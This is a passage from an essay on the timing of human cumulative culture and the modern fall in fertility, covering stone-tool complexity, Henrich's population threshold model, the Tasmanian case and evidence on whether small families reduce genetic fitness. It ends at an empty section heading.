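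Stone tools are the longest record of what hominins knew. A toolmaker hits one stone with another to knock off sharp flakes, and more elaborate methods add steps, such as preparing the edge of the stone before striking it. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted these steps and looked for the point at which toolmaking took too many to manage without cumulative culture. Their baseline came from the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, the efforts of inexperienced people, and experiments that struck flakes at random, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology* reports that the sample was 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites.

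| Tools | Steps in the sequence |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. Other finds from the period support this conclusion. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* emphasises hafting, the fixing of a stone blade to a handle. Hafting often needs an adhesive and is very hard to learn just by watching.

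The date is less certain than the numbers make it look. The complexity of the most complicated tools rose much more than that of the simplest, so people went on making simple tools alongside complicated ones. The more sites archaeologists have to search, the more complicated their most complicated find will tend to be. Paige had faced a similar problem in his dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022), which compared 1,197 collections of tools. He concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about two million years ago, because by then they were using methods that random flaking was unlikely to produce. He was much less sure when the pace picked up. The best-supported dates fell within the past million years, but they were sensitive to errors in the ages of sites and to the large share of recent ones. His estimate for the start of cumulative culture moved by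 more than a million years between the dissertation and the article. He also notes that some researchers think even Neanderthals lacked cumulative culture, while others attribute it to the earliest members of the genus *Homo*.

Hominins seem to have kept the skill of making stone tools without interruption, but they improved it slowly. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of African sites with Oldowan tools, the simple flakes and cores that appear from about 2.9 million years ago. They found no gap long enough to suggest that hominins had ever forgotten how to make them. Hand axes, the teardrop-shaped tools of the Acheulean tradition, first appeared about 1.8 million years ago. Researchers whose work Emory University (2021) describes found that making a hand axe is roughly twice as complex as making a flake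 tool, and quite different measures gave the same result. One was how far a computer could compress the sequence of actions by replacing repeated patterns with rules. The anthropologist Dietrich Stout, who took part in the research, says humans needed a couple of million years to make this leap.

### A revolution 50,000 years ago?

The archaeologist Richard Klein has long argued for a much later and sharper turning point. Cave art, ornaments and finely made bone tools became common in Europe around 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, and Klein suspects that a genetic change affecting the brain had given people fully modern language shortly before. Yudkowsky's estimate of a 50,000-year takeoff implies a similar date. But Klein's explanation would be a problem for the evolutionary argument, because it makes the change in individual cognition sudden too.

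In 2000, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected the idea of a revolution, arguing that its supposed innovations had appeared in Africa at different places and times, tens of thousands of years before they reached Europe. Later finds have mostly strengthened their case. Key's review lists wooden spears, digging sticks and structures by at least 400,000 years ago, possible stone blades in southern Africa from about 500,000 years ago, and the Still Bay industry of finely shaped stone points there between 77,000 and 70,000 years ago. Some of these techniques were regional, and they did not all appear together.

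In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) looked for a sudden change in how people taught one another. They listed 103 practices from the Palaeolithic, including fish hooks, burials, poisons and the use of pigments, and scored each for 19 ways a learner might have picked it up. For example, watching from a distance might have been enough for some practices, while others would have needed spoken explanation or lessons broken into parts. Explanation alongside demonstration became the main method from about 300,000 years ago, and lessons broken into parts became the main method only after 75,000 years ago. They found no abrupt change at any point, which they consider incompatible with the idea that a single biological change produced modern cognition.

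These scores are informed guesses about lessons that nobody recorded. Colagè and d'Errico assigned them, then consulted one to three specialists on each practice and changed about 12 per cent of the scores as a result. They also checked that errors in dating or the decay of perishable objects were unlikely to have created the overall trend.

Teaching could have changed gradually even if people suddenly began making more symbolic objects. Colagè and d'Errico cite work by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who asked whether symbolic objects seem more common after 45,000 years ago only because younger objects survive better, and concluded that the increase was real. But the lack of an earlier increase is weak evidence that earlier people had different minds, because some present-day African foragers, whose cognition is as modern as anyone's, would leave very little symbolic material for archaeologists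 to find. The increase therefore looks like a real change in behaviour, but there is no good evidence that a new kind of brain caused it.

### Farming and industry

A takeoff judged by its results can seem to have started much later. Farming began in several parts of the world from about 12,000 years ago, when there were probably a few million people. By 1800, there were about a billion. Starting from four million, that is eight doublings in almost 12,000 years, or one about every 1,500 years. The next three doublings, to today's eight billion, took a little over two centuries. The early population figures are rough, but no plausible correction would remove the acceleration.

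Population is only one sign of collective ability. It also increases that ability, because larger populations have more inventors, as *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* points out. The growth of knowledge also accelerated late. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes an old study by Lehman, who counted outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields and found that they began to multiply with the scientific revolution. The article fairly objects that a rising count of discoveries does not show that technologies were becoming more complex. But it does show that people were learning faster, which seems more important for the evolutionary argument.

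Which date to choose depends on what the takeoff is supposed to explain. Soares's example of airspeed suggests a date in the industrial era. Hunters with hafted spears already depended on cumulative culture 300,000 years ago, but it had not noticeably changed human airspeed.

### How a slow cause can produce a fast change

None of these accelerations requires an equally sudden cause. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model in which modest changes in population decide whether a culture gains or loses skills. Suppose that *N* people practise some skill, such as making nets, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best of them. Copying is hard, so a typical learner falls short of the expert by an amount α. Learners also vary because of luck, mistakes and experiments, and β measures how widely their results spread. Now and then somebody surpasses the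 expert and becomes the person everyone copies next. Each generation, the average skill changes as follows:

change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*. The formula follows from the shape of the curve that Henrich chose for learners' results, a Gumbel distribution, which is like a bell curve with a longer tail on the side of high skill. The best of *N* people drawn from this curve is on average β ln *N* better than the mean. Imitation then costs the typical learner α, but the long upper tail pulls the average learner back up by 0.577β. Skill accumulates only if the gains exceed the loss, and setting the change to zero gives the critical population:

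*N*\* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β expresses how hard a skill is to pass on. The following table works out the threshold for four ratios, and the change per generation, in units of β, for groups of two sizes:

| α/β | Critical population *N*\* | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.87 | +2.49 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.49 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
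| 9 | 4,551 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

If a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it will keep improving at easy skills but begin to lose a skill with a ratio of 8, even though everybody is as clever as before. If a group grows from 1,000 to 4,000, it will begin to improve at that skill.

Henrich's formula produces a bend in the curve at the threshold rather than a jump. With a ratio of 7, a group of 600 loses 0.03β of skill per generation and a group of 650 gains 0.05β. This small difference in size reverses the direction of change, and the effects build up over many generations. Population growth beyond the threshold brings diminishing returns, because each doubling adds the same 0.69β to the change per generation. Explosive growth needs something more, such as better tools that feed more people, who then invent better tools.

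In 2015, Oren Kolodny, Nicole Creanza and Marcus Feldman proposed another source of bursts, which *Game-Changing Innovations* summarises and extends. In their model, a rare new idea opens the way to many related ones. Attaching a blade to a handle, for example, makes it worth trying axes, stone-tipped spears and stronger glues. The archaeological record would then show long quiet periods before each rare idea and rapid change after it, even if neither the climate nor human brains had changed. *Game-Changing Innovations* concedes that this explains small, frequent bursts better than the great upheavals. It suggests that those came from innovations that changed the conditions under which culture evolves.

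Contact between groups can have a similar effect. Two isolated groups that each have ten tools, with none in common, can each try 45 pairings. When they meet, they have twenty tools and 190 possible pairings, including 100 that neither group could have tried alone. *Greater than the sum of its parts* models populations that exchange ideas in this way and finds that rare migration can set off temporary bursts of invention. Some inventions in the model also raise the number of people the land can support, so small changes in population have disproportionately large effects on the number of tools. Henrich's formula lacks this kind of amplification.

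### Tasmania

Henrich's test case is Tasmania, where cultural growth seems to have reversed. People walked there about 34,000 years ago across land that joined it to Australia, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 items in their toolkit. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, spear-throwers and sewn canoes.

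The Tasmanians lost some of their ancestors' technology. People there made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but at a site called Rocky Cape these became steadily rarer. There were three stone tools for every bone tool about 7,000 years ago and fifteen about 4,000 years ago, and by about 3,500 years ago bone tools had vanished. Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites at about the same time, and later Tasmanians refused fish in disgust when Europeans offered it. One archaeologist suspects that the earlier fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, but Henrich replies that his case doesn't depend on fishing. Stone tools, which are easier to copy, got slightly better over the same period. Henrich's model predicts this mixture of loss and improvement, because a shrinking pool of learners becomes too small to maintain hard skills before it becomes too small for easy ones.

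Other archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up these things because they were no longer worth the effort in a cold place with plenty of seals. Henrich responds that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, kept their bows, fishing nets, sewn capes and bark canoes in a similar but harsher climate. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. This comparison weakens the climate argument, but two cases cannot establish that population was the cause.

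Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model in 2009 to many small groups linked by migration, and used it to explain the supposed human revolution. In their simulations, skills accumulated when groups were dense or well connected. They estimated from genetic data that Europe 45,000 years ago was about as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa had been many thousands of years earlier, when similar objects first appeared there. On this account, symbolic culture could appear in one region long before another, or appear and then vanish, without any difference in cognition.

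### Doubts about the population models

Critics answer that population size does not explain the changes that archaeologists have found, in Tasmania or elsewhere, and that the models rest on unrealistic assumptions about learning. The assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person is clearly open to this criticism. Henrich reports that in some small societies 70 to 80 per cent of craft skills seem to pass from parent to child, although other studies put the influence of parents at about 5 per cent. He argues that copying parents would slow cultural evolution but not change the threshold.

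That reply also depends on an assumption. In Henrich's equation, children who copy their parents match them on average, whereas people who copy experts fall short. If children instead fall just as short when copying their parents, half of all learners copy their parents, and the best person keeps the same lead over the average, then the gain from copying the best, β ln *N*, reaches only half the learners. The logarithm of *N* must then be twice as large to make up for the losses. For a skill with a ratio of 7, the threshold rises from 616 people to about 380,000, a size few Stone Age populations could have reached. There is still a threshold, but its position depends so heavily on how people learn that the formula cannot date anything by itself.

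*N* is also hard to measure. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that where many people learn from a few, a population can behave like a much smaller one, so a head count may mislead. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that larger populations had more tools, and more complex ones, in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups, but they acknowledge that other tests on living societies have given conflicting results. Even a consistent correlation would not show which causes which, since better tools can also support more people. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* notes that mobility, the resources people use and the stability of the environment are rival explanations.

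These objections are a serious problem for explanations of particular episodes, but less of a problem for the general claim that steady growth in population, contacts or ideas can produce uneven results. Uneven results require only some feedback or some inventions that depend on others, and few people would deny that human history contains both.

### Gradual cognition, sudden culture

Whether human culture took off "suddenly" depends on the date chosen for the takeoff and the timescale used. The table below lists each proposed takeoff with the state of the brain at the time, assuming 25 years per generation.

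| Proposed takeoff | Years ago | Generations ago | Average brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex stone tools | 600,000 | 24,000 | Growing, and faster than before |
| Late "human revolution" | 50,000 | 2,000 | Near its peak |
| Farming | 12,000 | 480 | Past its peak |
| Industry | 250 | 10 | Past its peak |

A change that takes tens of thousands of years is fast by the standards of genetic evolution but slow compared with a human lifetime. A gene whose carriers leave 1 per cent more offspring takes more than 900 generations to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of a population. In 2,000 generations, selection could spread some useful variants but would have had little time to rebuild a complicated drive. Yet somebody living 45,000 years ago would probably have used much the same tools as her grandmother, whereas a person born in 1900 could have seen both the first aeroplane and the Moon landing.

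The evolutionary argument requires cognition to rise first and culture to follow, which does not fit the Middle Pleistocene date. Brains were growing quickly when stone tools became more complex, and each may have driven the other. The change also took hundreds of thousands of years, which is not sudden even for genetic evolution. The later dates fit much better. Since farming began, and especially since industrialization, collective ability has grown enormously without comparable growth in brains, so culture did change much faster than biology.

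Its drawback is that the contrast is sharpest for the takeoffs that came long after humans began to depend on culture. People lived with cumulative culture for at least hundreds of thousands of years before the industrial age, and during that time selection could adapt their drives to a life full of learned skills. If their behaviour separated from fitness only in the industrial age, culture alone cannot have been enough to cause the separation.

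## When human reproduction stopped tracking fitness

To work out when behaviour separated from fitness, we need to know how people reproduced before modern times, when that changed, and whether they left fewer descendants as a result. The last question is easy to overlook, but a woman with two children could in principle leave more great-grandchildren than a woman with eight.

### Foragers and farmers

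Having as many babies as possible is often a poor way to leave descendants. The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones made this case for the !Kung, who foraged in the Kalahari Desert in southern Africa. !Kung women carried their small children and the food they gathered over long distances, and usually waited about four years between births. In one of the earliest evolutionary studies of human fertility, which Sear, Lawson and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding variation in human fertility*, describe, Blurton Jones tested whether this spacing struck the best balance between bearing children and feeding them. Some invented numbers show why a long gap might be best for a woman who can bear children for twenty years:

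| Years between births | Births | Share who grow up | Children who grow up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 35% | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 60% | 4.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 84% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |

A woman here who gives birth every two years has twice as many babies as one who waits four years between births, but fewer of them grow up.

It is less clear how close real people came to the best number of children. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, cite some evidence that people in traditional societies came close, as well as conflicting work. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* uses registers that Finnish clergy had to keep by law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to follow women, their children and their grandchildren. It reports a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those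 children did. In nineteenth-century Utah, parents with more children died sooner, and losing a parent made children less likely to survive and have families of their own. Trade-offs like these mean that the largest families weren't always the best, but they don't prove that people settled on the best size.

The link between wealth and children is better established. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that richer people in small-scale societies often have more children, especially where wealth consists of food. Material possessions are also associated with more children, particularly for men. Sear and colleagues mention historical accounts of powerful men who fathered close to 1,000 children. There are plenty of exceptions, many of them in communities that have joined a market economy, which suggests that markets may have played a part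 in the later change.

None of this required people to want fitness, or even to plan their families. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, explain that a woman's hormones respond to how well she eats and how long she breastfeeds. When food is the only wealth, a family with more of it will tend to have babies closer together than a family with less, mostly because of these bodily responses.

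Farming does not seem to have changed this. In 1988, Campbell and Wood compared a large sample of subsistence societies and found no significant difference in fertility between foragers, small-scale gardeners and farmers. Bentley, Jasieńska and Goldberg (1993) re-examined the question because other anthropologists had cited the comparison so often. The dispute is about whether farmers had more children than foragers, not fewer, so it gives no reason to think that reproduction stopped tracking fitness when farming began.

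### Exceptions older than industry

In every period, some people behaved in ways that appear to reduce fitness. Infanticide, which the Ayoreo practised often, is the least clear example. A baby born too soon after the last one can endanger an older child who has already survived the most dangerous years, so a mother who kills the newborn may end up with more surviving children.

Celibate religious orders are harder to explain in terms of genetic fitness. A niece or nephew carries half as many of a person's genes as a child does, so a monk who would otherwise have raised four children makes up the loss only if his vow leads his siblings to raise eight extra children. Celibacy did sometimes help families. A noble house could save a dowry by sending a daughter to a convent, or keep its land together by sending a younger son to a monastery. But eight extra children is a lot, and most monks and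 nuns probably did lose fitness. They were a minority almost everywhere, however, and celibate orders have to recruit members born to people outside the order.

Sear and colleagues note that contraception and abortion have also existed throughout recorded history. In the second century BC, the historian Polybius complained that Greeks were raising only one or two children to leave them rich, and the emperor Augustus later penalised Romans who stayed unmarried or childless. The leading families of Geneva were limiting births by the late seventeenth century, and French dukes did the same soon afterwards. In some Western European countries, a quarter of women remain childless, and Sear and colleagues trace such childlessness in the region back at least a couple of centuries.

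These cases make it hard to name a single moment when behaviour stopped tracking fitness. They also show that people who badly wanted small families could have them long before modern technology. What changed around 1800 was that ordinary people began to want small families and continued to want them.

### The fall in births

Demographers usually measure fertility by the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Sear and colleagues compare 70 populations in which couples did not deliberately limit family size with 70 in which they did. The first group averaged 6.1 children per woman and the second 2.6, but the range within the first group was wider than the gap between the two averages.

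France was the first country to move from high fertility to low. Kaplan and colleagues date the start of its decline to the beginning of the nineteenth century, and the start of the decline in most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand to between 1880 and 1920. Swedish women kept having between four and five children each until the last quarter of the nineteenth century.

Much of what historians know about these dates comes from the European Fertility Project, which the demographer Ansley Coale set up at Princeton University in the 1960s. According to Sear and colleagues, the project aimed to test economic explanations of the decline against sociological ones. Its researchers collected records for hundreds of provinces and divided the births in each by the number the same women would have had at the Hutterites' birth rate. The Hutterites are a North American religious sect whose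 married women averaged almost 11 children in the early twentieth century. The researchers considered a decline to have begun once this ratio had fallen by 10 per cent.

Economic explanations fit the evidence poorly. Fertility had fallen by 10 per cent in both England and Hungary by around 1890, within a few years of each other, although England was the most industrial country in Europe and most Hungarians worked on the land. Provinces that shared a language often changed at about the same time, which suggests that couples were influencing one another. Once fertility had started to fall, it rarely returned to its old level.

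The 10 per cent mark makes the dates look more exact than they are. If one couple in ten has half as many children as before, the index falls by only 5 per cent. It falls by 10 per cent when one couple in five has done so, so small families may already have been fairly common by the official start of a decline.

Fertility declines that began later were often faster. In Europe, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, fertility fell from typically more than five children per mother to fewer than three, and in most countries the decline lasted from the second half of the nineteenth century until about 1970. Kaplan and colleagues report marked declines in most of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East between 1965 and 1985. Iranian women had about six and a half children each in the early 1980s and about two by the early 2000s, a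 larger fall in twenty years than most of Europe had in a century. The decline began last in Africa, around the 1980s, according to Liu and Lummaa (2013), and has since stalled in parts of the continent.

The UN Population Division's latest estimates, *World Population Prospects 2024*, put world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, the level at which each generation roughly replaces itself, and nearly a fifth are below 1.4. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the UN's world figure is too high. They estimate that the rate is at most 2.19 in 2026, just under their replacement level of 2.20, though they admit that so small a difference could be measurement error (Qazinform, *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*). The table combines their figures for single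 countries with one for Singapore from IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

| Country | Children per woman, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.51 |
| Iran | 1.35 |
| Colombia | 1.01 |
| Thailand | 0.87 |
| Singapore | 0.87 |

Fewer births do not always mean lower fitness. Suppose a couple in 1750 had six children and half died young, while a couple in 1900 had three and nearly all lived. Both couples raised about three. Some of the decline in births only offset the fall in child deaths. In most countries deaths fell first, so for a while couples had as many babies as before and far more of them grew up. Shortly before people began to leave fewer surviving children, they were leaving more than almost any earlier generation.

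But to judge whether behaviour tracks fitness, we have to compare it with what people could have done instead. The couple in 1900 were richer than the couple in 1750 and faced less risk of losing a child, so they could have raised six. The Hutterites, for example, farmed in an industrial country with access to its medicine, and their numbers grew very quickly. By this test, a population at 2.25 births per woman clearly falls short of the fitness it could achieve, and one at 0.87 falls much further short, unless small families bring some advantage that appears only in later generations.

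### Do small families pay off later?

In 1986, the demographer Daniel Vining put a problem to biologists who explained human behaviour by natural selection. As Liu and Lummaa recount, he observed that high-status families in modern societies no longer turned their advantages into more children. Researchers have found the same pattern in countries where births fell later. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that, in a group of Chilean women, those of higher social position had fewer children.

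Those who defend small families as an adaptation answer that modern children are expensive in ways that earlier children were not. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains why. Children used to help produce food, relatives helped look after them, and parents could not control much of what determined whether they survived. Modern children earn nothing for many years, their relatives often live far away, and parents can expect money spent on their education to pay off. So parents who divide their money among fewer children may give each a lasting advantage. If the children pass that advantage on, a small family might eventually have more descendants than a large one.

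This defence makes a testable prediction. A couple with two children will match a couple with four only if each of the two leaves twice as many descendants as each of the four. The number of later descendants should therefore rise with the number of children up to some modest family size, then fall.

In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues used interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether men had the number of children that would give them the most grandchildren, and found that they did not. Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, but they did not have enough extra children to make up for there being fewer of them. Goodman and colleagues point out weaknesses in the sample, which included only men and was recruited opportunistically. The study also stopped at grandchildren, whereas the benefits of wealth might take longer to appear.

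Goodman and colleagues had much better data. They began with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their descendants up to 2009. They also knew the occupations of these people's parents and how many children the parents had, so they could compare small and large families over several generations.

The evidence supported the social half of the defence well. People from families of one or two children had better marks at school than people from families of seven or more, by a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely marks varied). They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The benefit was greatest in families already well off, and some of it reached the original parents' great-grandchildren.

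The genetic half of the prediction failed, since descendants of small families were not more likely to marry or to have more children. Although children from large families died young more often, people who grew up with many siblings had slightly higher fitness on average than those who grew up with few, and each large family had more of them.

To measure long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues added up, for all of a person's living descendants:

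estimated fitness = sum of (relatedness × further children the descendant can expect)

A person shares half of her genes with a child, a quarter with a grandchild and an eighth with a great-grandchild. A grandson who can expect one more child adds 0.25 to his grandmother's total. A newborn great-granddaughter who can expect 1.8 children adds about 0.23. A daughter who is too old to have more children adds nothing, because her children are already counted. The total therefore estimates how many more times the person's genes will pass to a new generation.

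Goodman and colleagues plotted estimated fitness against the number of children people had and found a straight line, which did not flatten or bend down even for the largest families. The number of children accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in estimated fitness. People in the group averaged 1.7 children, and Goodman and colleagues conclude that the number that would have maximised fitness was far higher.

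Neither study was an experiment, so couples with seven children may have been unusually healthy, and frailer couples might have done worse by copying them. Goodman and colleagues allowed for the parents' social position, which removes only some of this worry. Their data also come from one region of a country with a generous welfare state, and they call for replication elsewhere. Bolund et al. (2017) set the Swedish result against others that conflict with it. Still, an unmeasured difference between couples would have to be very large to mask a twofold difference in how many descendants each child leaves, and there is no trace of a peak anywhere near two children.

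In a longer-term version of the defence, James Boone and Karen Kessler argued in 1999 that high status improves fitness through rare disasters, when the poor die and the rich survive. No study of four peaceful generations could rule this out, but the Swedish data make it less likely because the educational advantage of small families faded. Family size accounted for 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among the original parents' children, 1.1 per cent among their grandchildren and 0.3 per cent among their great-grandchildren. A family would have to keep having few children to renew its advantage, and larger families would soon have far more descendants. If one family has two surviving children in each generation and another has four, the second has 32 times as many descendants after five generations. For the smaller family to end up with more descendants, the disaster would have to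 come soon or kill a vastly higher proportion of the larger family.

*The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that many early attempts to explain low fertility were theoretical models rather than studies of what people did. The models showed that having a small family could increase genetic fitness under certain conditions. It did not do so in the two populations that researchers studied most directly. The premise that human behaviour broke with genetic fitness seems to be true of modern societies, mainly in the last two centuries.

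### Culture, factories and the pill

We can compare each proposed date for the cultural takeoff with the start of the French decline, again assuming 25 years per generation.

| Proposed takeoff | Years ago | Wait until France's decline | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex stone tools | 600,000 | About 600,000 years | 24,000 |
| Late "human revolution" | 50,000 | About 50,000 years | 2,000 |
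| Farming | 12,000 | About 11,800 years | 470 |
| Industry | 250 | About 25 years | 1 |

If cumulative culture were enough to separate behaviour from fitness, it is very hard to see why the separation took 24,000 generations, or even 470. Over nearly all of that time, better tools and more food seem to have meant more surviving children. Culture was certainly necessary, since it produced money, schools and vaccines. But the separation depended on some particular part of late culture, not just on the general ability to accumulate knowledge.

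The timing of the fall in birth rates in France and Britain is evidence against industry as the cause, although the last row of the table seems to support it. Most French people in 1800 were farmers, and they started having smaller families decades before factories reached them. Britain had more factories than any other country, but its birth rate stayed high until the late nineteenth century. If factories had set off the decline, Britain's birth rate should have fallen first.

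People who make the evolutionary argument usually name contraception as the cause. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists among the rival hypotheses the idea that people evolved to want sex, modern contraception separated sex from reproduction, and selection has not had time to catch up. The dates don't fit this well either. French couples around 1800 relied mostly on withdrawal, a method at least as old as the Book of Genesis. Rubber condoms came decades later, and no country approved the contraceptive pill until 1960. By then, the people in the Uppsala study were between 31 and 45. They had most of their children without the pill, and they averaged fewer than two.

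Better contraception must have made small families easier to achieve, and it probably helps explain why later declines were so much faster and deeper. But it did not start the change. Even now, its effect on behaviour is limited. Sear and colleagues report that nearly half of pregnancies in Europe and the United States are unplanned.

Kaplan and colleagues' explanation depends less on any one invention. They think that people evolved to invest in their children's skills, and to invest more when skills bring greater rewards. Among foragers this investment had a limit, because a child can only learn so much about hunting. In an economy where wages depend on schooling, parents can always spend more. Money also broke the old connection between wealth and fertility, because having more money doesn't make a woman ovulate more often. And once nearly every child survives, parents have less reason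 to have extra children in case some die. This explanation fits the industrial world quite well, but it does not easily explain the fall in births in rural France.

Apart from the French case, most of the evidence points to a group of changes that arrived together: fewer child deaths, wages that depended on schooling, things to buy, and the example of neighbours with small families. The toy case at the start of this discussion, in which an invention adds a slightly more appealing option, is therefore a poor match for how the decline began. Withdrawal was already an old option when changes in people's surroundings gave far more of them a reason to use it. This was still a self-generated distribution shift, since people had built those surroundings, but no single invention caused it, and keeping one off the market could not have prevented it.

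### How sudden it was, and whether ability caused it

The break was extremely abrupt by the standards of natural selection. Most of Europe went from large families to small ones in three or four generations, and Iran did so in less than one, which left almost no time for genes to change in response.

To the people living through it, the change was gradual. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that fertility in the average country has fallen by about 0.062 births per woman each year since 1950, or about one birth every sixteen years. Officials could see the decline in their annual statistics, and French politicians worried about it for much of the nineteenth century. The decline was also uneven. Sear and colleagues point to the years-long baby boom after the Second World War and a sharp fall in the 1970s, neither of which demographers predicted. The human break was therefore fast relative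 to the process that had shaped human drives, but it took decades and people could see it happening.

Individual cognition cannot explain the timing of the break, because it had not noticeably changed for tens of thousands of years. A rise in collective ability is a better candidate, since science, industry and medicine grew fastest in the same two centuries in which fertility fell. Yudkowsky is right to place the break long after the arrival of farming and during a burst of technology.

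The match between growing ability and falling birth rates is weaker when individual countries are compared. France adopted small families before Britain, although Britain was ahead in machinery, and birth rates in less industrialised Hungary fell at about the same time as in England. Singapore and Thailand now have the same birth rate, although Singapore is several times richer. If growing ability directly pulled behaviour away from fitness, birth rates should have fallen first and furthest in the most capable societies, but they did not reliably do so. Ability seems to have made the break possible, by keeping children alive and creating the jobs and schools that compete with large families, but it did not determine when or how far each country's birth rate fell.

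It is also hard to describe the decline as people getting better at satisfying their drives at the expense of fitness. Sear and colleagues report that women in low-fertility countries tend to say they want more children than they end up having. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that many of them postpone having children while they study, establish a career or look for a suitable partner, and then find it harder to conceive. In these cases people have failed to reach their own goal as well as to maximise fitness, and greater ability has not helped them. Singapore's government has committed close to S$7 billion to encouraging marriage and parenthood in the 2026 financial year, according to IntelliNews, after a decade in which the country's fertility fell from 1.24 to 0.87.

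## How culture can turn behaviour against fitness

Birth rates fell too fast for genes to have changed much, so the cause must lie in people's surroundings or in what they learned from one another. Researchers have proposed some mechanisms in which people want what they always wanted but end up with fewer children, and others in which they come to want fewer children. The evolutionary argument usually relies on the same desires producing different behaviour, but much of the evidence about birth rates suggests that people's desires changed too.

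### Old drives in new surroundings

An evolutionary mismatch occurs when an inherited drive operates in conditions unlike those in which selection shaped it. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of sucralose and contraception are both mismatches.

The French decline already counts against modern contraception as the original cause. People also use contraception to space births, not only to stop having them. In her review *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Heidi Colleran notes that users in sub-Saharan Africa often have more children than non-users. Many evolutionary psychologists favour mismatch as an explanation, but Colleran finds almost no theoretical work on how it would lower fertility. Without such work, it is hard to say when mismatch should have reduced births or how fast.

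A misleading cue can also make a drive go wrong. *Influences on communication about reproduction* (Newson, Postmes and colleagues, 2007) describes Paul Turke's 1989 suggestion that people evolved to judge how many children they could raise partly by how many relatives were around to help. If so, a couple living far from their parents and siblings would feel short of help however much money they had, and would put their effort into one or two children.

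The desire for status used to bring people more surviving children, but it may have come to work against fitness in a similar way. Where high status takes ten years of study and another ten of long working hours, pursuing it can take up most of a woman's fertile years. These mismatch explanations fit the dates better than the pill does, because they don't depend on any single invention. But they are harder to test, since almost any feature of modern life could count as a misleading cue.

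### Copying the prestigious and the many

People cannot test everything they learn, so they use shortcuts. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, argued in a 1985 book that selection favoured some of these shortcuts because they usually work. These include prestige bias, a tendency to copy people whom others respect, and conformist bias, a tendency to adopt whatever most people do.

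Prestige bias is useful because it is often unclear why somebody succeeds. A boy who wants to hunt well can't tell whether the best hunter owes his success to his arrows, his patience or his diet, so he does well to copy all three. But he will also pick up habits that are useless or harmful. In *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes an account of an experiment from Richerson and Boyd's later work. Some subjects heard an opinion about student activism from an expert on the subject, some heard one from an expert on the Ming dynasty, and some heard none. Subjects tended to agree with whichever expert they had heard, and the Ming scholar was as persuasive as the expert on activism.

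Boyd and Richerson used prestige bias to explain small families. Far fewer people can run a company than can become parents. If postponing children helps people win such jobs, the winners will tend to have small families, and they are also the people whom others notice and imitate. A teacher with two children may influence a thousand pupils. The imitators may have fewer children without caring about family size, simply because they copy the long education and late marriage.

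This account assumes that prestigious people already have fewer children, and Colleran points out that most such models do too. In earlier societies the rich often had more children. Hanson suggests that this might have begun to change once wealthy parents could buy their children advantages. A child with few siblings then got a larger share and rose higher, so people who copied the elite were increasingly copying people from small families. That would fit the early declines in fertility among Geneva's leading families and French dukes, although those declines do not show that anyone outside those circles was copying them.

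Conformity holds back a new norm while only a minority favours it and speeds its spread once a majority does. Suppose that each person asks three adults, chosen at random, and adopts the family size that at least two of them favour. If 40 per cent of adults favour small families, only 35 per cent of the people who ask will. If 60 per cent favour them, the share rises to 65 per cent, and three more rounds take it to about 90. Conformity could not have started the fall in births, but it may help explain why fertility rarely returned to its old level.

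### How a norm can spread while its carriers have fewer children

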